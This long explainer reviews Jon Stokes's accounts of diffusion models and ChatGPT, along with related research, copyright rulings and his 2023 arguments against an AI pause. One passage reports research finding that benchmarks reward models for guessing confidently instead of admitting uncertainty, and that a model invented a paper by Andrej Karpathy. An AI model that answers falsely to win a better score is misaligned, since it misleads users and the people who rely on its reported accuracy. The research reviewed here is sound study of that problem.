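# Jon Stokes's explainers of ChatGPT and large language models

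## Jon Stokes and his account of prompting as a search

Jon Stokes is a software engineer and technology writer whose newsletter explains generative AI (programs that produce new text, images, video or code) to readers without technical training. In 1998 he and Ken Fisher founded Ars Technica, a news site known for its detailed coverage of computer hardware, and he later wrote a popular book on microprocessors. He is chief product officer of Symbolic.ai, according to New York Encounter's short biography *Jon Stokes*. He founded the company in 2024 with Devin Wenig, a former chief executive of eBay, according to an Inc. magazine article excerpted in *Newsroom AI Platform Hooks Up With Dow Jones Media Empire* (2026).

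Symbolic.ai makes AI tools for newsrooms. In January 2026 it announced a deal with News Corp, the owner of Dow Jones. In its press release, *Symbolic.ai Partners with News Corp to Deploy AI Publishing Platform*, the company claims productivity gains of up to 90% on complex research tasks at Dow Jones Newswires, but does not explain how the gains were measured. In *Dow Jones strikes deal with AI company*, Roush (2026), quoting Inc., noted that Newswires was then the only News Corp team using the software as a core part of its work. Stokes now sells the kind of tool he explains, though his 2022 and 2023 explainers predate the company.

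Those explainers use a few terms from machine learning. A model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called weights, and only slightly on rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. Ordinary use afterwards does not change the weights. A prompt is the input that a user gives the trained model, such as a question or the description of a picture.

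### The series of autumn 2022

Stokes set out his basic picture in a four-part series that began on 8 September 2022, according to upcarta, a catalogue of recommended articles. Stable Diffusion, a free image generator associated with Stability AI, had been released seventeen days earlier, and ChatGPT was almost three months away. *AI Content Generation, Part 1* covers the basics of machine learning. Part 2 covers tasks and models, Part 3 Stable Diffusion, and Part 4 what might come next. Stokes was enthusiastic from the start and promised his readers "superpowers". He wrote for people who make things for a living and wanted to use the new tools, or at least to understand how the tools were affecting their markets. He also wrote for journalists, academics, investors and founders, and offered to help readers who were building AI products find funding.

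Stokes started with fundamentals because, while drafting tutorials for particular tools, he had found that a tool could change within hours as its makers released new versions. He therefore sorted the subject into layers, with machine learning at the bottom and applications at the top, and argued that the higher layers change faster. In his view, a reader who knows the lower layers can make sense of a new product at once, because it is built on the same ideas. This requires no matrix arithmetic, he thought, only a working sense of what the software is doing. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, two of the products he used as examples, have long since been replaced, but the terms defined above still apply to their successors.

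### Every file is already a number

Stokes starts from the idea that every digital file is a number, because its string of ones and zeros can be read as a whole number in binary. His example is a tiny file containing the bits 0010, which is the number 2. Every song, film and photograph that a computer could hold therefore already has a place on the number line, whether or not anyone has made it. On this view, creating a file means locating it. Stokes compares the idea to Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", about a library that holds every possible book.

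The claim is true with one small correction. The bits 10 and 010 both represent the number 2, so recovering a file from its number also requires knowing the file's length. The claim is also of little use without a way to find particular files on the number line. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, takes up 6,291,456 bits. The number of possible pictures of that size is 2 to the power of 6,291,456, which is nearly 1.9 million digits long. Almost all of those pictures look like static, so finding a good one by chance is practically impossible. As Stokes describes it, a trained model adds an internal representation of a useful part of this space.

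This leads to his main idea, that a prompt is best thought of as a search query rather than a command. The model translates the query into coordinates and returns "the file that's closest to your coordinates", often after several rounds of narrowing in. In his comparison of web search with image generation, crawling the web corresponds to training, searching to prompting, refining a search to refining a prompt, and filtering the results to changing the model's settings. Just as a search engine covers only the pages it has crawled, a model covers only the region of possible images that its training data reached.

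The resulting advice is to treat a first prompt like a first web search, by looking at the results, changing the wording and trying again. The analogy also explains why users in 2022 added phrases such as "trending on artstation" to their prompts, a habit that puzzled newcomers. ArtStation is a site where professional illustrators show their work. According to Stokes, the phrase moves the query towards the region that the model associates with pictures whose captions contained those words.

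### Coordinates and neighbours

A single number line doesn't work well for this purpose, because distance along it need not reflect how similar two things are. Changing the first bit of a picture file moves it halfway across the range of numbers, yet the picture may look the same. Stokes therefore replaces the line with latent space, by which he means a space of several dimensions where each dimension measures some feature and similar things lie close together.

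In his example, Stokes scores vehicles from 0 to 10 on three features: how much they resemble an automobile, a bicycle, and a horse and buggy. He gives a motorcycle 3, 4 and 0. Two more vehicles, with invented scores, can show how nearness works. The distance between two vehicles is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores.

| Vehicle | Automobile | Bicycle | Horse-and-buggy | Distance from the motorcycle |
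|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle (Stokes's scores) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Racing bicycle (invented) | 0 | 10 | 0 | √(9 + 36 + 0) ≈ 6.7 |
| Pickup truck (invented) | 9 | 0 | 1 | √(36 + 16 + 1) ≈ 7.3 |

The bicycle is slightly nearer. But suppose we add a fourth feature, the presence of an engine, and score the motorcycle and the truck 10 and the bicycle 0. The truck stays at 7.3 while the bicycle moves out to √145, or about 12.0, so the truck is now nearer to the motorcycle. Similarity therefore depends on which features the space records. A person picks the three features in Stokes's illustration, whereas a real model learns far more of them in training, and few match a word as neatly as "bicycle" does.

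During training, the model also associates each picture's caption with the same region as the picture, so a typed phrase can serve as a set of coordinates. Stokes adds that a model trained on images alone would still separate trucks from covered wagons, but nobody could reach either region by typing its name. He then describes other tasks as searches too. Making an image uses words to find a picture, labelling an image uses a picture to find words, and altering an image uses a picture to find a nearby picture.

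### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. *Text-to-Image*, an explainer from the same period, reduces the method to four ideas: diffusion, conditioning on text, guidance and latent space.

Training runs the process backwards. The computer takes a picture from the training set and mixes in random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The computer then compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the weights accordingly.

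Suppose a point in the picture has the value 0.8 and the random noise for that point is −0.5. At a fairly high noise level, the mixture might be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.5) = −0.033. (The squares of the two multipliers add up to 1, which keeps the overall spread of values steady.) A network that correctly estimates the noise at −0.5 can recover the original value by calculating (−0.033 + 0.433) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If it estimates −0.4 instead, it gets about 0.63. Such errors are large when there is a lot of noise, so the program removes only part of the noise, makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner result, and repeats the process, typically for a few dozen steps.

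To make a new picture, the program starts with only noise. A separate text encoder, CLIP, turns the prompt into numbers that steer each estimate. A technique called guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. In Stable Diffusion, the network makes two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

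All of this happens on a compressed version of the image. *stable diffusion a tutorial*, a set of lecture slides, lists the autoencoder that does the compression alongside the denoising network and the text encoder. The autoencoder shrinks a 512-by-512 picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a forty-eighth as many, and expands the result at the end. Engineers call this compressed form the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a narrower use of the term than Stokes's, which refers to a map of concepts. The compressed form is closer to a small, blurry stand-in for one picture, and much of what the system has learned about trucks and bicycles is stored in the weights of the denoising network.

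### A search with no stored pages

The search analogy fits this description only in part. Denoising does narrow in on a picture, as Stokes says, but the picture doesn't exist beforehand, as a web page does before anyone searches for it. The result depends on the starting noise as well as the words, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time the noise changes.

Read charitably, Stokes's claim that files already exist means that the model's weights fix in advance what every combination of noise, prompt and settings would produce, much as the rules of arithmetic fix the product of two numbers that nobody has yet multiplied. This is defensible, since the same combination always produces the same picture. But most people don't understand a web search this way. A search result has an address and an author, and a search can find nothing. An image generator supplies no source and returns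 something for every prompt, including prompts for things its training data never contained.

Stokes saw part of the difficulty, writing in *AI Content Generation, Part 1* that the model is "not a database" and holds no pictures in a readable format such as JPEG. Its weights record edges, shapes, colours and abstract concepts, from which something similar to a training image can be recovered. Yet a few paragraphs earlier he writes that Stable Diffusion has "memorized" the part of the space on which it trained. He puts the word in quotation marks, which leaves open how literally to take it. Researchers have since tested the claim.

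Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, picked the 350,000 images that recurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data. They used each image's caption as a prompt to generate 500 pictures, each from new starting noise. The 500 would normally differ, so where many came out almost identical, the researchers suspected that the model was reproducing one particular image and compared the result with the original. They found 109 near-copies, or about three for every ten thousand images they tried. The rate for an ordinary image is presumably lower, because they had tried the likeliest candidates. The count also includes only what one method found in an early version of the program. Still, it rules out the strong claim that such a model never keeps a training image.

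The low number is in some ways the more surprising result, because on a finite set of pictures, the network that scores best on the training task is one that memorises them. Given a noisy input, its ideal answer is an average of the training pictures, weighted by how well each one fits. As the noise falls, the best-fitting picture gets nearly all the weight. A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore return the nearest stored picture, as a search engine does. Real models are useful because their training stops before that point.

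Bonnaire, Urfin, Biroli and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, explain why developers can stop training before a network memorises its training images. They trained networks on sets of face photographs of different sizes and also analysed a simplified model mathematically. The network begins to produce good new images after about the same amount of training however large the set is, but the training needed before it begins to reproduce training images grows in proportion to the size of the set. To use invented figures, if memorising started after 200,000 steps with 1,000 photographs, it would start after about 400,000 steps with 2,000. With a very large set, developers finish training long before memorising starts. This fits the earlier finding that copying concentrates on duplicated images, because if a picture appears hundreds of times in the set, the network sees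 it as often as it would see a picture from a much smaller set.

The "not a database" part of Stokes's description is usually more accurate than the "search" part, but "search" is more accurate for a small number of images that are repeated many times.

### "Remix", "collage" and the courts

The distinction soon became relevant in court. In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI and two other companies in a federal court in California. In their complaint, they described Stable Diffusion as a "collage tool" that remixes the work of millions of artists. Stokes objected that same month to the words "remix" and "collage". His objection fits his account from the year before, in which the model keeps features rather than the pieces a collage would need.

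Besides using the metaphor, the artists also argued that the companies had copied billions of images without permission to train the model, and that the model itself contained compressed copies. To support the second claim, they could quote Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, who had spoken of compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Taken literally, the remark cannot be right. It implies compression of 50,000 to one, while a good-quality JPEG is compressed roughly ten to one, and Carlini and colleagues recovered only a handful of images after a determined effort. But the remark still made it awkward to claim that the model stored nothing. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original claims in October 2023 but let the artists redraft them, and in August 2024 he allowed the central copyright claims to proceed.

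A British court has ruled on what a model contains. The picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs without permission, as Gould (2026) recounts in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected that argument in November 2025, finding that the model does not store or reproduce the photographs, a view close to Stokes's.

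Getty did win on trade marks, a result that Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, presents as a liability that providers cannot pass on to users. The narrow finding concerned early versions of the program, some of whose pictures carried recognisable Getty or iStock watermarks. One would expect a model to reproduce a watermark, because it recurs across so many training images. Pinsent Masons reports in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

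A regional court in Munich has since ruled the other way. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, sued the song generator Suno over six compositions. The judges held that a model contains a copy of a work if the original can be extracted from it, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). They compared such a model to a JPEG or an MP3, formats that also discard detail and store numbers from which a computer rebuilds an approximation. Stokes had used the JPEG to show what a model is not, but his argument has a gap, because a model that holds features instead of readable files may still hold copies. A better test is whether the original can be extracted, and the answer varies from one work to the next. The Munich ruling is compatible with the research on memorisation if it is read as applying to works that a model has in fact memorised.

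Stokes's objection does not address copying during training. A developer must copy pictures to train on them, whatever the weights hold afterwards. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling against an AI company that had copied protected material from Thomson Reuters to build its training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026). The court rejected the company's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The material was legal text, so the ruling does not settle the image cases, where courts may weigh the facts differently. In one image case, Evox Productions, which photographs cars, alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of its pictures to train image generators, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car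 Pics, Suit Says*.

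## How his ChatGPT explainer describes probabilities and the token window

A few months after his series on image generators, Stokes applied the same way of thinking to text in *ChatGPT Explained: A Normie's Guide To How It Works*. MyHub.ai, a site for annotated bookmarks, quotes the post at length. The post most likely dates from late February or early March 2023. It mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which launched in early February, as Pike (2023) recorded in *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish*. It also treats a 32,000-token model as still to come, and OpenAI announced one on 14 March.

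Stokes complained that people were talking about ChatGPT "in unhelpful ways". They treated it as a person and had no practical sense of its main parts or how those parts fit together.

### From one set of symbols to another

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a program that learns from a large body of text and writes new text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word). Stokes describes such a model as a function that takes in a structured collection of symbols and returns a related one. The symbols may be letters in a word, words in a sentence, pixels in an image or frames in a video, so the definition covers Stable Diffusion as well as ChatGPT.

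It also covers a program that spells words backwards. Stokes accepts that the word "related" hides the hard and expensive part, and says that more abstract and subtle relationships take more technology to capture. In one of his examples, the contrast between a mature and an immature cat is probably physical, but a writer might mean temperament. He brings in probability because several relationships are possible and some are likelier than others. He argues that more storage and computing power let a model relate its inputs and outputs in richer ways.

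### The hydrogen atom and the cat

Stokes illustrates a probability distribution with the electron in a hydrogen atom. Physicists cannot predict where a measurement will find the electron, only how likely each place is, and they draw these probabilities as a cloud that is denser where the electron is more likely to be found. Stokes describes each text that a model could produce as a point in a similar cloud. He compares pressing "Submit" to taking a measurement, because it yields a single text.

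ChatGPT may therefore answer the same question about a cat by saying once that the cat is alive and the next time that it is dead. Stokes warns against concluding that the model knows the cat's condition. In his account, the distribution has a region of texts that people would read as saying the cat is alive, next to a region of texts they would read as saying it is dead. An expensive training process shaped these regions. He calls the whole space of possible outputs "latent space", the term he used in 2022 for his map of concepts.

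The comparison with physics should not go much further. The physicist Matt Strassler explains that a wave function assigns a complex number to each possibility, and that the square of the number's size gives the probability. Complex numbers can cancel when added, which produces interference patterns. A language model computes ordinary probabilities, and a random number generator then picks among them. As with Stable Diffusion, the same random numbers and arithmetic would produce the same output, but nobody can reproduce an electron's behavior this way. Wolfram (2023) gives a similar warning about "temperature", the setting that controls how random the output is. Its formula comes from statistical physics, but he knows of no physical connection.

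### One token at a time

A model selects one token, adds it to the text and then selects another, though the orbital picture could also suggest that it selects a whole answer at once. Evan Morikawa, who led the applied engineering team at OpenAI, says in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* that each choice depends on the input and on everything generated so far.

Developers build the list of available tokens from data. According to notes on *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, they usually start with the 256 possible values of a byte, give a pair that often occurs together its own number, and repeat. GPT-4's list has 100,277 tokens. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023) point out in *A blind spot for large language models* that a word such as "cat" therefore reaches the model as a number, without the shapes of its letters, and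 they connect this with ChatGPT's trouble with palindromes at the time.

A rule of probability called the chain rule reconciles Stokes's picture with this procedure. If the upright bar means "given", then for any prompt:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose that after "The cat is", a model gives "alive" a probability of 0.7 and "dead" 0.3, and that the token after that is either a full stop or "and".

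| Text | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The cat is alive. | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| The cat is alive and … | 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.28 |
| The cat is dead. | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| The cat is dead and … | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.03 |

The four probabilities add up to 1, and the two "alive" rows add up to 0.7, the size of Stokes's "alive" region. A cloud of whole texts and a series of small choices are therefore two ways to describe the same probabilities.

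To make the first choice, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "alive" if the number is below 0.7. Someone who asks ten times has about a 97% chance of seeing a dead cat at least once. Whoever sets the temperature partly controls how much the answers vary. Lowering it to 0.5 changes the split to about 0.84 and 0.16. At zero, the program always writes "alive", although the model still gives "dead" a probability of 0.3.

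The prompt also affects the probabilities. If it begins "Nobody has fed the cat for two months", they might become 0.05 for "alive" and 0.95 for "dead", even though the model's weights stay the same. Stokes writes that "the probability space does not change shape in response to the tokens". This is true of the fixed rule that links each possible input to a set of probabilities, but the probabilities for the next token change with every token added.

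Writing in order causes a problem that the orbital picture leaves out, because a model that has written "dead" must continue from there. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press, Merrill and colleagues (2023) asked models questions such as whether a particular number is prime. The models often gave a wrong yes or no first and then supported it with a false claim, such as an incorrect factorisation. When the researchers presented those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Many of the errors thus came from committing to an answer too early, even though the models could do the arithmetic needed to detect them.

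### Why some answers are false

Stokes then asks whether developers can shrink the regions of untrue text, and whether they should, a question that leads into his arguments about regulation. To shrink these regions, developers in early 2023 could change the text used for the initial training, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They could also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer.

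These later stages change a model's behaviour a great deal, though they teach a helpful manner more easily than accuracy. UNM's *LLM literacy series* gives the same message about feeling overwhelmed at work to two versions of Ministral, a small language model. The version with only the initial training continues the message, while the fine-tuned version replies to it as an assistant would.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) explains where many hallucinations, the engineers' term for plausible but false statements, come from. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern to people's birthdays. If the training text gives a person's birthday only once, the model has little basis for telling the true date from any other. The researchers prove that the share of facts like this that appear only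 once sets an approximate minimum for the error rate after the initial training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof assumes that the model answers. A model can avoid the error by responding "I don't know", but the researchers argue that most benchmarks discourage this by awarding one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with 25% confidence in an answer then gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing. If the benchmark deducted three points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose two points on average (0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2), and guessing would raise the model's average score only above 75% confidence.

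Alongside the paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first.

Stokes's picture of true and false regions therefore needs another region of texts in which the model declines to answer. Developers can make these texts more likely without knowing the correct answer to each question, so declining is a more practical target than truth.

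His picture also suggests a way to catch errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary. The measure is zero if every answer means the same thing, and 0.88 bits for the 70–30 split over the cat. A high value suggests that the model may be inventing its answer. The method misses errors that the model makes consistently, as it might with a popular misconception.

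### Readers, authors and the chat format

Stokes thinks only humans can interpret a text. In his view, a language model is not an author and intends nothing, so its output has no author's meaning to recover. He suggests that ChatGPT may be "humanity's first practical use for reader response theory", an approach in literary studies in which readers supply much or all of a text's meaning. He regards the chat window as a design that imitates conversation, as a calendar app might imitate a paper diary. He writes that ChatGPT "doesn't think about you" and is only shouting symbols "into the void".

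The historian Bret Devereaux made a related point in ACOUP's *Collections* in February 2023. He argues that chatbot designers make use of people's tendency to see human thoughts and feelings in pets and even objects.

Antikythera's *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* takes the opposite view. It describes an experiment in which ChatGPT interpreted Henry James's ambiguous story "The Figure in the Carpet", and concludes that the responses are "more than probabilistic projections" and that language models have cognitive capabilities. This evidence is unlikely to persuade Stokes, because if readers supply the meaning, they will find it in a fluent interpretation from any source.

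Nonsense makes a better test. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice reads "Jabberwocky" and gathers that somebody killed something. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) points out that she can do so because the poem keeps many ordinary English words. The paper reports that language models can also recover the meaning of passages in which nonsense has replaced the content words. Evidently, a good deal of meaning survives in the arrangement of a text, and a program can recover it without a human reader's help.

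The most direct evidence on whether a model knows anything comes from studying its internal workings. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable approximation of the model from parts called features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to work out how the model reached an answer, then checked each explanation by altering the matching activity in the original model.

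In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. In another test, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and features for the word "rabbit" became active before it began the line ending in that word. So a model that writes one token at a time can still prepare for later ones.

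The researchers also found features that make the model decline a question by default, and others that respond to familiar names and suppress the refusal. When asked which sport an invented person called Michael Batkin played, the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially suppressed the refusal, it answered chess. The model can make a similar error without interference. When asked for a paper by Karpathy, whose name it recognised, it gave one he did not write.

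These results suggest that it isn't simply a mistake to say the model knows things. The model holds information about Texas, combines it with other information, and has a rough, fallible signal for whether it can answer. Whether this counts as knowing depends partly on whether knowledge requires understanding or experience, which the experiments don't address. The experiments also covered only one model, and the researchers estimate that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

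The probability distribution also doesn't imply that a model knows nothing. A nervous witness's answers could be described with a distribution too, and the witness might still know what happened. Stokes's claim is more defensible if he means that a single answer is poor evidence of knowledge.

His remark that ChatGPT "doesn't think about you" needs a similar qualification. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu, DePodesta and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model could estimate a user's age, gender, education and social class. When the researchers altered the corresponding activity, the model's answers changed to suit a different kind of user. The model therefore adjusts its answers to an estimate of its user, though this isn't evidence that it cares about the user or experiences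 anything.

### The token window

Stokes's advice about memory has held up better. A language model takes in and returns tokens, and the token window, now usually called the context window, is the maximum number it can take into account at once. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so the model by itself remembers nothing. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic engineer Jason Clinton, who explains that tens of thousands of identical servers run the company's Claude model from the same unchanging file.

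ChatGPT seems to remember because its software adds each exchange to a transcript. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that the software resubmits all the earlier text with every new message. Stokes calls the token window a "shared, mutable state" that he and the model develop together. Programmers use the phrase for data that several parts of a program can read and change, often as a warning, because one part's mistake then affects the others. The same problem arises in ChatGPT, where a false statement in the second answer stays in the transcript and the model reads it again before writing the third.

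As a made-up example, suppose each question takes 100 tokens and each answer 300. An 8,000-token window then holds twenty exchanges. The model processes the whole transcript again for each new question, so by the end of the twentieth exchange it has taken in 78,000 tokens of input, counting repeats. To fit a twenty-first question, the software has to remove some of the text. If it drops the oldest exchange, and the user gave a name only there, the model can no longer use that name.

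| Window (tokens) | Example | Exchanges of 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, early 2023 | 10 |
| 8,000 | GPT-4, standard version, 2023 | 20 |
| 32,000 | The larger model Stokes was expecting | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | Anthropic's current models, 2026 | 2,500 |

The first two sizes come from Willison's notes on OpenAI's June 2023 announcements. The last comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI for Humans*, which cites Anthropic's estimate that a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words.

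Stokes saw early that a larger token window would do more than allow longer chats. He expected 32,000 tokens to be enough to "load up the model with fresh facts", such as customer service histories or book chapters. OpenAI soon gave developers similar advice. In a passage Willison quotes in *Items tagged gpt3*, the company calls fine-tuning less reliable for recalling facts and compares putting information into the message to "taking an exam with open notes". Supplying the right text is therefore another way to reduce false answers, and ordinary users can try it. Stokes wrote again about the practical side of this in 2025.

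### What a chatbot now knows about its user

According to MyHub.ai's summary, Stokes also said that the chat history was all ChatGPT knew about a user. This was true for most users in early 2023, although the model could have learned about well-known ones from its training text. In March 2023 Willison showed that ChatGPT could not open web pages, but would write a convincing summary of a page by guessing from the words in its address.

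Both limits soon loosened. OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March, which Willison expected to let ChatGPT use outside services such as restaurant listings. By July, users could write a profile of themselves that the model would see in all their conversations, according to hidden instructions that Willison quoted. In February 2024 OpenAI began testing a memory that carried details from one chat to the next, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. That month Willison judged that AI-assisted research using web search "actually works now", after waiting two and a half years for it.

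The claim is out of date if taken literally, but the mechanism behind it has changed less than the products have. A search result or a saved detail reaches the model as more text in the window. Kavi's *LLMs have no memory* describes the memory files as little notes that the model wrote for itself, and adds that a model has only its training data and its context window to go on. The difference still matters to users, because a new chat no longer guarantees a blank start and the notes that shape an answer may be hard to find.

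What a user types can also affect the weights of a future model if the developer trains it on old conversations. Understanding AI raised this possibility about OpenAI. A detail learned this way would not take up space in the window, and deleting the chat would not remove the detail from a model already trained on it.

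## His 2023 arguments on pausing and regulating AI

Within weeks of his ChatGPT explainer, Stokes was writing about whether anyone should slow the technology down. He was prompted by *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in late March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They also asked for new regulators, audits, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

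Stokes (2023), in *AI Safety*, a long post dated 30 March, called the plan "completely unserious". His objection has three steps:

1. The letter would stop research that makes models more powerful and let other AI work continue.
2. Nobody can separate the two in practice.
3. Developers must therefore pause all AI development or none of it.

Stokes calls the work that the letter would stop "gain-of-function" research. Virologists use the phrase for experiments that give a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals.

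He based the claim that nobody can separate the two on OpenAI's account of GPT-4. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the gains came from many small improvements, from the choice of data to the final tuning. A limit on the number of weights or chips would not restrict these improvements, and Stokes thought only "massively invasive" supervision could detect them. Harmless-sounding work contributes too, because researchers who learn to measure or explain a model also learn how to improve it.

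Stokes also feared that a partial ban would backfire. If some countries outlawed larger models, their researchers would look for other ways to make progress, and a country without the ban could combine those discoveries with bigger machines. That might produce a "fast take-off", a sudden jump to vastly more capable AI, which supporters of a pause especially want to avoid.

Stokes's last complaint is that nobody could say exactly what "more powerful" meant, because OpenAI was still asking the public to help it test GPT-4. He compares the letter to telling carmakers to stop building faster cars until somebody works out what speed is.

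In the post, Stokes also sorts the people in the debate into camps. Three of these worry about safety. The "language police" fear offensive text and disinformation, "x-riskers" fear that AI will destroy humanity, and "Chernobylists" fear a deadly accident when somebody connects a poorly understood model to a critical system. The others are "boomers", who fit AI into existing political quarrels, and "intelligence deniers", who reject the idea that the models are intelligent. Stokes considers himself a Chernobylist, but also an accelerationist who wants to keep building.

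The labels are polemical, and Stokes soon had to correct one. He had written that x-riskers think doom is certain, but after readers objected, he added in *AI Safety* that many of them consider it only a significant possibility. The correction matters because a modest chance of catastrophe could justify a pause if the pause reduced that chance.

### Computing power as a dividing line

Virology is a counterexample to his claim. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Officials had to argue over borderline projects and exempted some, but they restricted one kind of research for three years while other virology went on as before.

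In AI, the obvious place to draw a line is the amount of computing a training run needs. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and engineers can estimate the arithmetic beforehand. For a standard language model, it comes to roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

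Epoch AI, a research group, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, more than sixty times as much. An inspector could check such a figure without defining intelligence.

The letter had already endorsed a remark by OpenAI that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published the day after Stokes's post, the institute described the target as models "larger than GPT-4" and said that it was not asking for a halt to all research. A model's size is easier to check than its power, but the number of weights would have been a poor measure of size, because OpenAI had not published that number for GPT-4 and Stokes suspected that it was lower than GPT-3's.

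Lawmakers later adopted thresholds based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Stokes's claim that a limit of this kind would not stop progress is better supported. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. They also found that the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, over six months, better methods would multiply a developer's effective computing power by about 1.7 and larger runs would multiply it by about 2.1, for a combined increase of about 3.6 times. With a ban on larger runs, the increase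 would have been about 1.7 times.

These rough estimates assume that methods would improve just as fast without larger training runs to learn from. By these estimates, a narrow pause would slow progress considerably but not halt it, a possibility that "all or none" leaves out.

The comparison with cars also has a weakness, because developers did have a speedometer for some abilities, though not for those that nobody had thought to test. Stokes came close to noticing this himself. About twenty minutes after publishing, he added a passage from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The company had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Stokes correctly concluded that developers can forecast an ability if they have a test for it, but he left his argument about the letter unchanged.

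He also complains that nobody has ever seen the AI that safety advocates fear, and asks why people who are free to imagine a godlike machine shouldn't imagine one that loves us. That was a fair reply to some of the rhetoric of 2023, but the case for caution no longer depends on an imagined machine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons as a practical question of which safeguards developers install and how they test them.

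### What a short delay achieves

The Guardian (2023) reported in September that the letter had gathered more than 30,000 signatures but had not secured a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, said he had not expected the companies to stop. He blamed a "race to the bottom" between them, and his explanation did not involve trouble over definitions.

A small version of the experiment began in November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei still calls stopping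 or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the industry to slow down.

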